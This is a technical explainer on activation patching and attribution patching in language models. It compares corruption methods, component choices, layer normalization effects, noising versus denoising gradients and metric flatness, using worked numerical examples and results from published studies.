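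In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with token replacement, using exact denoising patches. In the first experiment, GPT-2 XL completed facts such as the location of a landmark, and they restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

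In the second experiment, on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the two methods picked out different heads. Some of the results with noise looked wrong. For example, one head in the first layer helps with the task by detecting the repeated name, but with noise it appeared to hurt performance.

Zhang and Nanda traced part of the problem to the name movers, attention heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the answer. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names. With noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that determine where the name movers attend. This recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only 49% of it after noise. So noise appears to disrupt the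 mechanism as well as remove the information about the names.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable prompt exists. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks token replacement produced the sharper peaks. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the outcome is very sensitive to the noise level. At a level slightly below the usual one, the model can still find the right answer. For attribution patching, the main advantage of noise is convenience, but the gap is large and the effect is hard to interpret.

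### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang compared exact patching with attribution patching for three kinds of replacement: zeros, activations resampled from other prompts, and activations from a prompt with one random token. The table gives the median relative error. "General check" refers to supplementary runs outside their main tasks.

| Model and task | Zeros | Resampling | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
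| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 13.2% | 4.9% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 9.4% | 13.3% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 19.2% | 17.0% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, general check | 18.3% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-1B, general check | 13.8% | 12.8% | 42.6% |

Zeros gave a higher error than resampling in four of the five comparisons. In three of those four, the difference was only about one or two percentage points, which partly supports what Kramár and colleagues expected. In the fourth, GPT-2 Small, zeros gave 2.7 times as much error as resampling.

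Distance could explain the GPT-2 figure. If the relative error is proportional to the length of the gap, a ratio of 2.7 means the squared gap is about 7.3 times as large for zeros. Setting (V + ‖μ‖²)/2V equal to 7.3 gives a ‖μ‖² of about 13.5 times V. That is plausible for prompts that share a template, since the prompts' activations would have much in common, and it fits the evidence that GPT-2's mean activations are far from zero. But Zhang and Wang's results can't show whether distance is the cause, because they report one median gap for GPT-2 and one for Gemma-2-2B, without separate gaps for zeros, resampling and random tokens.

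The same calculation gives one possible explanation for why zeros had the lower error in Pythia-410M. Zeros are closer to the original activation than an unrelated activation is if ‖μ‖² is less than V. The ratio of the zero gap to the resampling gap is smallest when the mean is zero, where it equals √(V/2V) = 0.71. The observed ratio of errors is also 9.4/13.3 = 0.71, so the exception would make sense if the heads of Pythia-410M had means near zero on these prompts. A second-order correction also removed 36% of the error for resampling, compared with 50% for zeros, as expected if resampling produced the longer gaps.

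There are other possible explanations. Zeroing a head may have a larger true effect than resampling it, which would lower the relative error even if the absolute error were the same. The two gaps also point in different directions, and the curvature may be weaker along one of them. The assumption that error grows in proportion to length is also doubtful for this model and task, where even a name swap is beyond the range of a second-order expansion. Measuring μ and V for each head would test the first explanation and would require only forward passes.

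The random-token results differed widely between models. In Gemma-2-2B, changing one token gave less than half the error of resampling, as the distance formulas suggest, but in Pythia-1B it gave more than three times the error of resampling. Zhang and Wang treat the Pythia-1B run as an outlier because its gaps were unusually large and it contained only 320 measurements. The run still shows that a one-token change can produce large gaps.

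Errors for the most important components don't show whether a natural swap is better than a random one. In all four models with results for both tasks, the top-five error was lower for indirect objects, which used a name swap, than for factual completion, which used a random token. The errors were 19.8% and 53.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 14.8% and 41.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But Greater-Than also used random tokens, and its error in Llama-3.1-8B was only 19.5%. Because the name-swap and random-token results come from different tasks, either the task or the corruption could be responsible for the difference.

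Zhang and Wang also swapped whole landmarks, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M. They expected longer gaps than with a random token because several tokens change at once, but they again report no lengths. The errors averaged 0.0034 and 0.0027 in absolute terms, so readers can't compare them with the percentages in the table.

### Activations that never occur

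A replacement can be close to the clean activation and still be off-distribution. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the rest. Its mean is 0, a value it never outputs. Replacing the activation with the mean always gives a gap of 2, while resampling gives a gap of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The expected squared gaps are 4 and 8, consistent with the formulas.

Now let the metric be M(x) = x², with a clean activation of 2, where the slope is 4. Mean ablation replaces 2 with 0, so the estimate is 4 × (−2) = −8, and the true change is 0 − 4 = −4. Replacing 2 with −2 gives an estimate of 4 × (−4) = −16, but the true change is zero. The linear estimate is therefore more accurate for mean ablation, with an error of 4 instead of 16. But mean ablation sets the activation to a value it never takes on real prompts. On those prompts the metric is always 4, so the neuron's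 actual variation has no effect on it.

The distance between the original and replacement activations therefore affects how accurate the estimate is, and the distribution the replacement comes from affects how to interpret the exact effect. Zhang and Nanda see off-distribution inputs as a general concern with ablation, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that replacements from real prompts tend to take the model less far off-distribution than ablations do. Replacements from real prompts can still take it off-distribution, because they combine one component's output from one prompt with everything else from another. The more the two prompts differ, the less likely that combination is to occur naturally.

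Attribution patching also can't distinguish mean ablation from the average result of many resamples. With the gradient fixed, averaging gradient · (a′ − a) over all possible a′ gives gradient · (μ − a), which is the estimate for mean ablation. In the example, half of the resamples give an estimate of 0 and half give −16, so the average is −8, the same as for the mean. The true average change under resampling is 0, compared with −4 for mean ablation. (The two estimates match only if the researcher averages signed scores. Averaging absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do, breaks the equality.)

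### What close prompt pairs hide

A close pair of prompts keeps the activation gaps small, but patching between them misses the components that handle whatever both prompts share. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" doesn't reveal the components that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer is a country.

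If such a component has identical activations in the two runs, its estimated and exact effects are both zero. Checking the estimates against exact patches from the same pair therefore can't reveal the omission, so the researcher has to use a different pair.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the names in an indirect object sentence, and Nanda suggests another. The table shows each one applied to the 14-token sentence, in which Mary receives the bag. The last column gives the number of tokens where the gap can be nonzero.

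| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Who receives the bag, and where that name stands | 5 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Who receives the bag, but not where that name stands | 13 |
| Mary and John … John | Where the recipient's name stands, but not who it is | 13 |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice | 5 |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether one occurs twice | 13 |

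The choice of replacement activations can determine whether patching detects the most important heads at all. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the giver, exact patching detected at most one of the three main name movers. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every method they tried detected all three. They suggest that the first corruption traces the position or identity of the recipient's name, while the second traces where the model processes the names themselves.

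Several close prompt pairs are usually better for exploring than an unrelated prompt that changes everything at once. The unrelated prompt would produce larger activation gaps, and the result wouldn't show which difference a component responds to. The extra pairs take little compute if the gradient comes from the clean run and the metric stays the same, because every corrupted prompt can then share the same clean activations and gradients. Trying all five swaps in the table takes six forward passes and one backward pass.

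Heimersheim and Nanda likewise recommend narrow changes for exploration. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend exact patches to every component outside it, using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The prompts need this variety because separate swaps can miss components that matter only in combination. For example, if either of two cues is enough to keep a component's output the same, changing one cue at a time leaves the gap at zero, and only changing both reveals the component.

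## Choosing which components to patch

The size of the activation gap between two prompts varies widely across the network. One attention head's output may hardly differ between the two runs, while the residual stream that contains it differs a great deal. The choice of what to patch can therefore make the error much larger or smaller, even after the researcher has chosen the replacement activations.

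### From one head to the whole stream

The residual stream is a sum, so its gap is the sum of the gaps of its terms. After eight layers of GPT-2 Small, the stream at one position contains the embedding, 96 head outputs and eight MLP outputs. Suppose 25 of these differ between the two runs, each with a gap of length 1, and the stream has length 50. Patching one of them moves the stream by 2% of its length. Patching the stream itself applies all 25 gaps at once. Their sum has length 5 (10% of the stream) if they are all at right angles, and 25 (50%) if they all point the same way. Heads that do the same job, such as the name movers, probably write in similar directions, so the true figure is likely in between. The percentages matter more than the lengths because later layers receive a rescaled stream.

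An early component's gap can be large relative to the residual stream, since the stream contains little else at that point. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, estimates were poor for the first MLP layer's output, as they were for the residual stream. They were good for the outputs of all the other layers and for the queries, keys and values inside heads. (Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies.) Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer also acts as an extension of the embedding, which later layers read in place of the token itself. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so there is little reason to expect the metric to follow a straight line from one token to another.

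### Layer normalization in two dimensions

The model applies layer normalization to the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, and again before computing the logits. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Some newer models, including Llama, skip the subtraction. The division is the nonlinear step, and it gives every vector the same length. If we take that length to be 1 and ignore the other steps, the output for a vector v is v/‖v‖.

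Moving v along its own direction changes only its length. Dividing by ‖v‖ removes that change, so the slope in that direction is zero. A small step at right angles to v leaves the length almost unchanged, so the division only scales the step by 1/‖v‖. The linear approximation therefore drops the part of the gap that lies along v and keeps the rest.

Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0) and the replacement is a vector of equal length at 60 degrees to it, (0.5, 0.87). The replacement already has length 1, so dividing by its length doesn't change it, and the first coordinate of the output falls from 1 to 0.5. The gap between the two vectors is (−0.5, 0.87), but the gradient at the clean vector is zero along the first coordinate, so the −0.5 has no effect on the estimated output, which is (1, 0.87). If the metric were three times the first coordinate, the true change would be −1.5 and the estimate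 would be zero.

A small gap at right angles to the activation causes far less error. For an activation of (1, 0) and a gap of (0, 0.1), the true output is (0.995, 0.0995) and the prediction is (1, 0.1), an error of about 0.005. Patching a single head usually resembles this case, because two unrelated vectors with 768 entries are typically only about 2 degrees from a right angle.

Nanda expected residual stream patches near the final layer to work almost perfectly, because the logits are nearly a linear function of the stream there. They failed, and Nanda blames layer normalization. To see how this can happen with the John and Mary prompts, suppose that the final stream at the last word has length 1 in both runs. It points 30 degrees away from a shared direction, toward the "Mary" side in the clean run and the "John" side in the corrupted run. Let the metric be 6 times the sideways coordinate,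 which is positive on the "Mary" side. The metric is then 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, so the true change is −6.

The clean vector is (0.87, 0.5) and the gap is (0, −1). Removing the gap's component along the clean vector leaves (0.43, −0.75), so the estimate is 6 × (−0.75) = −4.5. This misses a quarter of the true effect, even though the only nonlinear step between the patch and the linear readout is a division. In this symmetrical arrangement, the estimate captures cos²(θ/2) of the true effect, where θ is the angle between the two streams, which gives 97% at 20 degrees, 75% at 60 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees.

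### Holding the normalization factor fixed

Nanda's remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The predicted output is then the replacement divided by the clean vector's length. This makes the estimate exact in both 60-degree examples, because the clean vector and the replacement have the same length.

When the lengths differ, a fixed factor can make the estimate worse. For example, replacing (1, 0) with (1.1, 0.1) gives a true output of about (0.996, 0.091). The ordinary gradient predicts (1, 0.1), off by 0.01. With the factor fixed, the prediction is (1.1, 0.1), off by 0.10, because it includes a change in length that the real network would remove.

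Kramár and colleagues worked out the general case for a model that consists only of this division. Holding the factor constant helps whenever the clean and replacement vectors have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. It often hurts when the replacement is close to the clean vector. They expect it to help with residual streams but not with heads or neurons, though they didn't test this on a real network.

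Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from holding the normalization factor fixed when removing single heads in GPT-2 Small. They calculated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit (the effect that bypasses all later layers), once with the factor recomputed after removing the head and once with the original factor. Over 1,000 sequences of text, the two results differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect.

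One head can account for that much because removing it changes the length of the stream, which rescales everything else in it. If the rest of the stream contributes 20 to a logit, a 1% change of scale moves the logit by 0.2, which is half the effect of a head that contributes 0.4 directly. A difference between two logits should be affected less, since much of the shared part cancels.

Baroni and colleagues also tested whether layer normalization is the main obstacle to accurate attribution patching on residual streams. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the normalization divisors with constants one at a time, which reduced performance only slightly. They then compared attribution patching with exact patching on the stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, using denoising patches on 480 indirect object prompts. Attribution patching matched exact patching no better in the model without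 layer normalization than in a model that kept it and had the same amount of fine-tuning. The average improvement across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082).

So nonlinearities in the attention and MLP layers, rather than normalization, probably cause most of the error. Every stream that Baroni and colleagues patched still had to pass through at least one attention layer and one MLP layer. This is compatible with the two-dimensional example, where normalization causes an error of only a few percent if matched prompts produce streams just 20 degrees apart. Their evidence comes from one small model that had been altered by fine-tuning, but it suggests that holding the normalization factor fixed is worth trying mainly at the very end of the network.

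### Errors by type of component

Zhang and Wang measured the median relative error for several types of component. They used factual prompts and replaced one token with a random one.

| Component | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | – | 5.1% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Neurons, after activation function | 4.3% | 6.2% | – | – | – |
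| Neurons, before activation function | 35.2% | 35.4% | 32.8% | – | – |
| Whole MLP layer output | – | – | – | 45.6% | – |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | – | 42.1% | – | – |

In the two models that have figures for both, the error for the residual stream is 8 to 11 times the error for heads. Those results rest on only 480 and 240 measurements, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The low figures for heads are medians, so they are a poor guide to the few heads that matter most.

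Evidence about whole MLP layers is mixed. Qwen's median error of 45.6% is about as bad as the residual stream's, whereas Nanda found good estimates for every MLP layer in GPT-2 Small except the first. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since a median gives layers with tiny effects as much weight as important ones. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between estimated and exact effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on indirect object identification. Replacing the gradients with different backward rules raised it to 0.956. It seems possible that the first MLP layer has by far the largest effect, in which case a bad estimate for that layer alone could explain the low correlation.

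Size can't explain the difference between the two rows for neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number in both, but the error is about eight times as large before the activation function as after it in Pythia-410M, and about six times as large in Pythia-2.8B.

### Before or after the activation function

A neuron combines its inputs into a number z and outputs f(z), where f is the activation function. Nothing else in the network reads z. Replacing z with z′ therefore has exactly the same result as replacing f(z) with f(z′), and an exact patch gives the same answer either way. The estimates differ. With D′ for the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, they are

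before: D′ × f′(z) × (z′ − z)

after: D′ × (f(z′) − f(z)).

The second version computes the change in f exactly and approximates only the rest of the network linearly. Suppose that f is GeLU, z goes from −3 to 1, D′ = 2, and the later network is linear. The neuron's output rises from −0.004 to 0.841, so the true effect is 1.69, and the "after" estimate matches it. But GeLU is almost flat at −3, with a slope of −0.012, so the "before" estimate is 2 × (−0.012) × 4 = −0.10. A researcher relying on that estimate would dismiss the neuron as irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function for this reason.

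The equivalence does not automatically hold in models with gated MLP layers, such as Llama and Gemma, because a neuron's final output in these models is f(z) multiplied by a second number. Patching that output replaces both factors.

These errors are hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's conclusion that the error comes mainly from the later network rather than from the neuron's own curvature. The later network is the same for both estimates, so the fall from about 35% to 4–6% must come mostly from the activation function f. Their test used f″(z) without the factor D′, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, and leaving it out could hide a correlation. The activation function appears to matter a great deal for neurons patched before it, even though f″(z) alone is a poor measure of how much.

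Queries and keys have a similar problem because they feed directly into the softmax, the function that turns their dot products into attention weights. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is nearly flat. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys. Patching the attention head's output avoids the softmax but doesn't separate where the head attends from what it copies.

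### Splitting a large patch

Splitting a residual stream patch into small parts and adding up their estimates doesn't reduce the error, even though small components have smaller errors. Estimates within a layer add up exactly, so the total is the same as the estimate for the whole patch. Exact effects don't have to add up, because replacing two parts together can have an effect that neither has alone.

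For example, replacing the stream at an earlier word can change both how much a later head attends to that word and what the head copies from it. Suppose one part of the stream raises the attention weight from 0.2 to 0.8, another raises the copied value from 1 to 3, and the metric is weight × value.

| Patch | True change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
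| Both | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Both parts have perfect estimates, but the estimate for the whole misses more than half of the effect. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the gaps of the two parts, the quadratic error for the whole is

½δᵀHδ = ½δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + ½δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + δ₁ᵀHδ₂.

Patching each part separately, even exactly, can reveal only the first two terms. Here both are zero, and the whole error of 1.2 comes from the third, the cross term. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 cross terms, so a stream split into 100 parts has 4,950.

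Zhang and Wang split the residual stream much more finely with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of many features, most of them inactive on any given prompt. They tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 at one layer and 0.9996 at the other. The median error for whole residual streams in the same model was 42.1%. The tasks and measures differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are compatible. Accurate scores for features, heads or neurons are therefore no evidence that those scores add up to the effect of the layer or stream containing them.

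### When to patch exactly

Whole layers and residual streams are few enough that a researcher should usually patch them exactly instead of estimating the effect, as Kramár and colleagues also suggest. On the John and Mary pair, only five tokens can have a nonzero gap, so patching the residual stream before each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers takes 60 forward passes. Patching every attention and MLP layer output takes another 120.

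Two residual stream patches don't need a separate run. Replacing the embedding at the changed name turns the clean prompt into the corrupted one, and replacing the final residual stream at the last word reproduces the corrupted run's logits. The exact effect of either patch is the corrupted metric minus the clean metric, which the researcher already has.

Exact patching again takes a lot of compute on long prompts. An 80-layer model has 80,000 layer-and-position pairs on a 1,000-token prompt. For a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues recommend patching fixed blocks of components together, then looking inside the blocks with large effects. For many prompt pairs, they recommend patching random subsets and comparing the average result with and without each component. Both methods assume that effects roughly add up, so they can mislead in cases like the attention example.

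Attribution patching is most useful for heads and neurons, because there are many of them and their estimates are usually better. Researchers should patch neurons after the activation function. After attribution patching, they can exactly patch the highest-scoring components and any whose estimates are likely to be poor, such as queries and keys whose attention weights start near 0 or 1. A few exact patches can correct much of the error if errors are as concentrated as in the GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues.

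Nanda expects the estimates to be worst for early components that many later layers build on, and best for components close to where the researcher measures the metric. The researcher can choose a point before the logits. For instance, to find out what makes a name mover head attend to "Mary", the researcher can use the head's attention to that name as the metric, which leaves out every layer after the head.

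## Taking the gradient in the clean run or the corrupted run

After choosing the prompts and components, a researcher has to decide whether to take the gradient in the clean run or the corrupted run. Noising one head replaces a single activation in the clean run with its corrupted value. The gradient in the clean run is the slope at the start of that change, but for nearly every component, the gradient in the corrupted run is not the slope at the end. In the corrupted run, every component that responds to the changed word has a new activation, and any of them can change how strongly the output depends on that head.

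Denoising starts from the corrupted run, so the gradient there estimates the effect of denoising a component, just as the gradient in the clean run estimates the effect of noising it. The researcher therefore has to choose which effect to estimate before considering how accurate the estimate is likely to be.

### An example with two components

Suppose that two heads in the same layer account for the whole difference between the runs. Let u be how far one head has moved from its clean output (u = 0) to its corrupted output (u = 1), and let v be the same for the other head. Neither head feeds the other, so the researcher can set u and v independently. Zhang and colleagues describe patching with a similar function F, whose inputs are the distances that the components have moved. Here, let the metric be

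F(u, v) = 2u + v + 3uv − u².

This is 0 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, so it rises with corruption, as a model's loss would.

The slope of F with respect to u is 2 + 3v − 2u. The table gives this slope at all four combinations of clean and corrupted heads. The last row gives the true effect of u, which is F at u = 1 minus F at u = 0. (Denoising moves u from 1 to 0, so strictly its effect and its estimate both have a minus sign. Leaving the sign out makes the columns easier to compare.)

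| | v clean (v = 0) | v corrupted (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at u = 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Slope at u = 1 | 0 | 3 |
| True effect of u | 1 | 4 |

When u is noised, v stays clean (left column), and the true effect is 1 while the clean run's gradient is 2. When u is denoised, v stays corrupted (right column), and the true effect is 4 while the corrupted run's gradient is 3. The slope at the far end of the noising path is 0, which is not the gradient of either run. Using the corrupted run's gradient to estimate the noising effect would give 3, which is further from the true effect of 1 than the clean gradient's estimate of 2.

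Zhang and Wang draw the same distinction for methods that average gradients along a path. Moving one head's activation while all the others stay clean recovers that head's own effect, but moving every activation together also includes interactions between components.

### Curvature and interaction

The slope of F with respect to v is 1 + 3u, which doesn't depend on v. Noising v has an effect of 1, and the clean gradient is 1. Denoising v has an effect of 4, and the corrupted gradient is 4. Both estimates are exact, even though one is four times the other. The whole difference comes from u, which is clean in one run and corrupted in the other, so a difference between the two scores doesn't by itself show that either is wrong.

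For any metric without terms beyond the second order, three numbers determine the estimates and the true effects. Let g be the slope along a component's gap in the clean run, h the curvature along that gap, and c the amount by which corrupting everything else changes the slope. Then

| | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | g | g + h/2 |
| Denoising | g + c + h | g + c + h/2 |

For u, these numbers are g = 2, h = −2 and c = 3. The curvature h causes errors of equal size and opposite sign in the two estimates. The interaction c makes the two true effects differ but causes no error in either estimate. In a real layer, c is the sum of a component's interactions with all the other components whose activations differ between the runs. Such cross terms are also why the exact effects of small patches don't add up to the effect of a large one.

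The two gradients differ by h + c, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from curvature. The gradients can be equal even when both are wrong. If we change 3uv to 2uv in the example, both gradients for u are 2, but the true effects are 1 and 3. Averaging the gradients still gives 2.

In a few cases c is zero, and the component's path ends at the corrupted run. This is true of the embedding at the changed name and the final residual stream at the last word, the two components that each reproduce the corrupted run's output when patched alone. For these components, noising and denoising have equal and opposite effects.

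Prompts that differ less should also have a smaller c, because fewer components change between them. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's remark that denoising tends to detect too little and noising too much, and that a narrow set of prompts reduces both problems.

On some datasets the choice makes no difference to the average, apart from its sign. Suppose every John and Mary pair appears twice, with the clean and corrupted prompts exchanged the second time and the metric reversed to match. Denoising in one copy is then the same experiment as noising in the other with the sign flipped, so their average scores are equal and opposite, and so are their average estimates. Nanda points out this symmetry between the two prompts and suggests considering a corrupted prompt with a third name instead, as in "John and Mary … Charlie", where the model has no repeated name to use. The distinction between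 noising and denoising matters for such a pair.

### AND and OR circuits

In the AND and OR circuits from the beginning, components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising found both components of the AND circuit and neither of the OR circuit, and denoising did the reverse. The gradients give the same results. For AND, the metric is A × B and its slope with respect to A is B. For OR, the metric is A + B − AB and the slope is 1 − B.

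| Circuit | Noising A: true effect | Estimate from clean run | Denoising A: true effect | Estimate from corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four estimates are exact because the metric is linear in A when B is fixed. A researcher who noised the OR circuit could therefore find that every estimate matches the result of exact patching and still conclude that neither component matters.

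Both directions find a component that reads both A and B and passes on the result. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising finds the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects both words, while the head supplies only one. In the corrupted run, the neuron doesn't respond to "Nobel" without "Peace", so the head's gradient is zero or close to zero.

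Denoising thus tends to pick out late components that combine the outputs of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the components it finds as a cross-section of the circuit. That can be enough to learn where the model holds a piece of information, but it's a poor basis for listing every part the model uses.

Noising works less well with backup heads, which form an approximate OR circuit with the heads they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda mention one measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, noising a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. The head would probably still stand out, but it would look less important than it is.

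Nanda considers it stronger evidence to show that an activation is sufficient than to show that removing it does harm, since many things can harm a model. But denoising has a weakness when the metric is a logit difference and the two prompts are mirror images. If the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that only gives both names equal logits raises it from −3 to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery even though the patch has supplied no information about the right answer. Nanda and Heimersheim both warn about this. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether the right name's logit rose or the wrong name's fell.

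### Metrics that are flat in one of the runs

The metric can make one run's gradient useless even when the researcher has chosen the right effect to estimate. The clearest example is KL divergence from the clean output, whose gradient in the clean run is zero, as Syed and colleagues pointed out. Researchers like this metric partly because it penalises departures from the clean output in either direction, whereas leaving heads that work against the correct answer out of a circuit inflates the logit difference.

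The gradient of the KL divergence is generally not zero in the corrupted run. Suppose only "Mary" and "John" are possible answers, and the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The KL divergence in the corrupted run is then 2.7, and its slope with respect to the logit difference is −0.905. Denoising the final residual stream would raise the logit difference by 6, so the estimated change in KL divergence is −0.905 × 6 = −5.4. The true change is −2.7, because the patch restores the clean output exactly. The estimate from the corrupted gradient therefore has the right sign but is twice the right size, and it applies only to denoising.

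Probability and log-probability are nearly flat whenever the model is confident of the right answer. With only two possible names, the probability of "Mary" is a logistic function of the logit difference x:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The probability σ(x) is an S-shaped function of the logit difference x, with slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Suppose a patch lowers x from 4 to 3. The probability falls from 0.982 to 0.953, a true change of −0.029. The slope is 0.018 at x = 4 and 0.045 at x = 3, so the two estimates of the change are −0.018 (about 40% too small) and −0.045 (about 50% too large). Only the logit difference changes here, so x = 3 is the far end of the path. The figures for log-probability are almost the same, with a true change of −0.030 and estimates of −0.018 and −0.047.

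The errors are much larger if the patch reverses the answer. The table shows what happens when x goes from 4 to −4.

| Metric | True change | Estimate from x = 4 | Estimate from x = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −4.00 | −0.14 | −7.86 |
| Probability of "Mary" | −0.96 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

For log-probability, the clean gradient underestimates the change by 96%, and the corrupted gradient overestimates it by nearly a factor of two. For probability, the curve is flat at both ends, so both gradients underestimate the change by about 85%. Taking the gradient in the corrupted run instead of the clean run therefore helps for log-probability but not for probability. Using the logit difference removes this source of error.

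Flatness adds little error if the patch is small enough to stay on the flat part of the curve. Zhang and Wang compared five metrics on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, which they patched before the activation function. The relative error was 33.3% for the raw logit, 38.9% for the logit difference, and 40.9% for each of probability, log-probability and cross-entropy, with overlapping confidence intervals. Patching one such neuron barely changes the output, and over so small a change probability is nearly linear in the logit. Most of the error probably comes from the neurons' own activation functions, since almost nothing follows them in the network. The result is therefore weak evidence that flatness is harmless when patching a head that can reverse the answer.

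A flat metric also affects averages over prompts. In the two-name example, the slope of log-probability is the slope of the logit difference multiplied by 1 minus the probability of "Mary". That factor is 0.27 when x is 1 and 0.018 when x is 4. A head that has the same effect on the logits in both cases therefore gets a score 15 times as large when x is 1, and an average will mostly reflect the prompts on which the model is less confident.

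*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes attribution patching using the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability in the clean run, and warns that the estimate is unreliable where that gradient is close to zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure for edges in circuit discovery. Where the loss is flat around the clean run, the estimate is too low even for an edge that matters.

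### Flat regions inside the network

A better metric doesn't help when the flat region is inside the network. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key changes, the softmax that sets the attention weights reduces to a logistic function, so the same curve describes how much a head attends to one word. Suppose a patch takes x from 4 to 0. The attention weight falls from 0.98 to 0.50, a change of −0.48, but the slope at 4 gives an estimate of −0.07. Kramár and colleagues identify this as a main reason attribution patching with the clean gradient misses important queries and keys.

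The slope at 0 would give an estimate of −1.0, about twice the true change. For exploration, an overestimate is the better error because an exact patch will expose it. This doesn't mean the researcher should switch to the corrupted run, even if the attention weight there is 0.50. What the head copies and how later layers use it may also have changed, so the corrupted gradient might be large or small for reasons unrelated to the patch.

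Saturation can also hide the components of an AND circuit from both gradients. Let the metric be σ(10(A + B − 1.5)), which is close to 1 only when A and B both equal 1. Noising A with an exact patch lowers the metric from 0.993 to 0.007. This shows that A is necessary, so noising is the right experiment for finding it. But the slope in the clean run is only 0.07, so the clean gradient estimates a change of −0.07 and misses more than 90% of the effect. The corrupted gradient estimates the effect of denoising A instead. Its value, about 0.000003, is nearly correct because denoising A alone has almost no effect.

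### A test of the clean gradient

Syed and colleagues compared clean-run estimates with exact noising for every edge between components in a small model that completes docstrings, the descriptions of a function's arguments in Python code. The R² was 0.27, so a straight line through the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. The fitted slope was 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

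The slope is weak evidence for that conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52 = 1.02. The estimates and the exact effects were about equally spread out, and the slope is below 1 because the points are scattered around the line. Swapping the two variables would give a slope of 0.27/0.531 = 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that attribution patching makes edges look half as important as they are.

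The better evidence for overestimation comes from individual edges. Syed and colleagues took an edge with an unusually high estimate and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. The metric followed a concave curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. With v held at 0, the two-component example has the same shape: F(u, 0) = 2u − u² starts with a slope of 2 but rises by only 1. Corrupting the real edge slightly improved the model's performance, and the clean gradient overestimated the improvement. (Plotting such a curve is a useful check on any single component.)

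Two more outlier edges, both starting at the model's embeddings, had similar curves. Syed and colleagues suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input, which bends the curve in a way they did not see for edges between other components. If so, the overestimates may occur mostly at the start of the network. The clean gradient can also underestimate an effect, as it did for the GPT-2 head that detects repeated names.

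The method found circuits despite its poor estimates. On two of the three tasks Syed and colleagues tested, ranking edges by the clean gradient recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patches. On the third task, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, the metric that doesn't work with the clean gradient.

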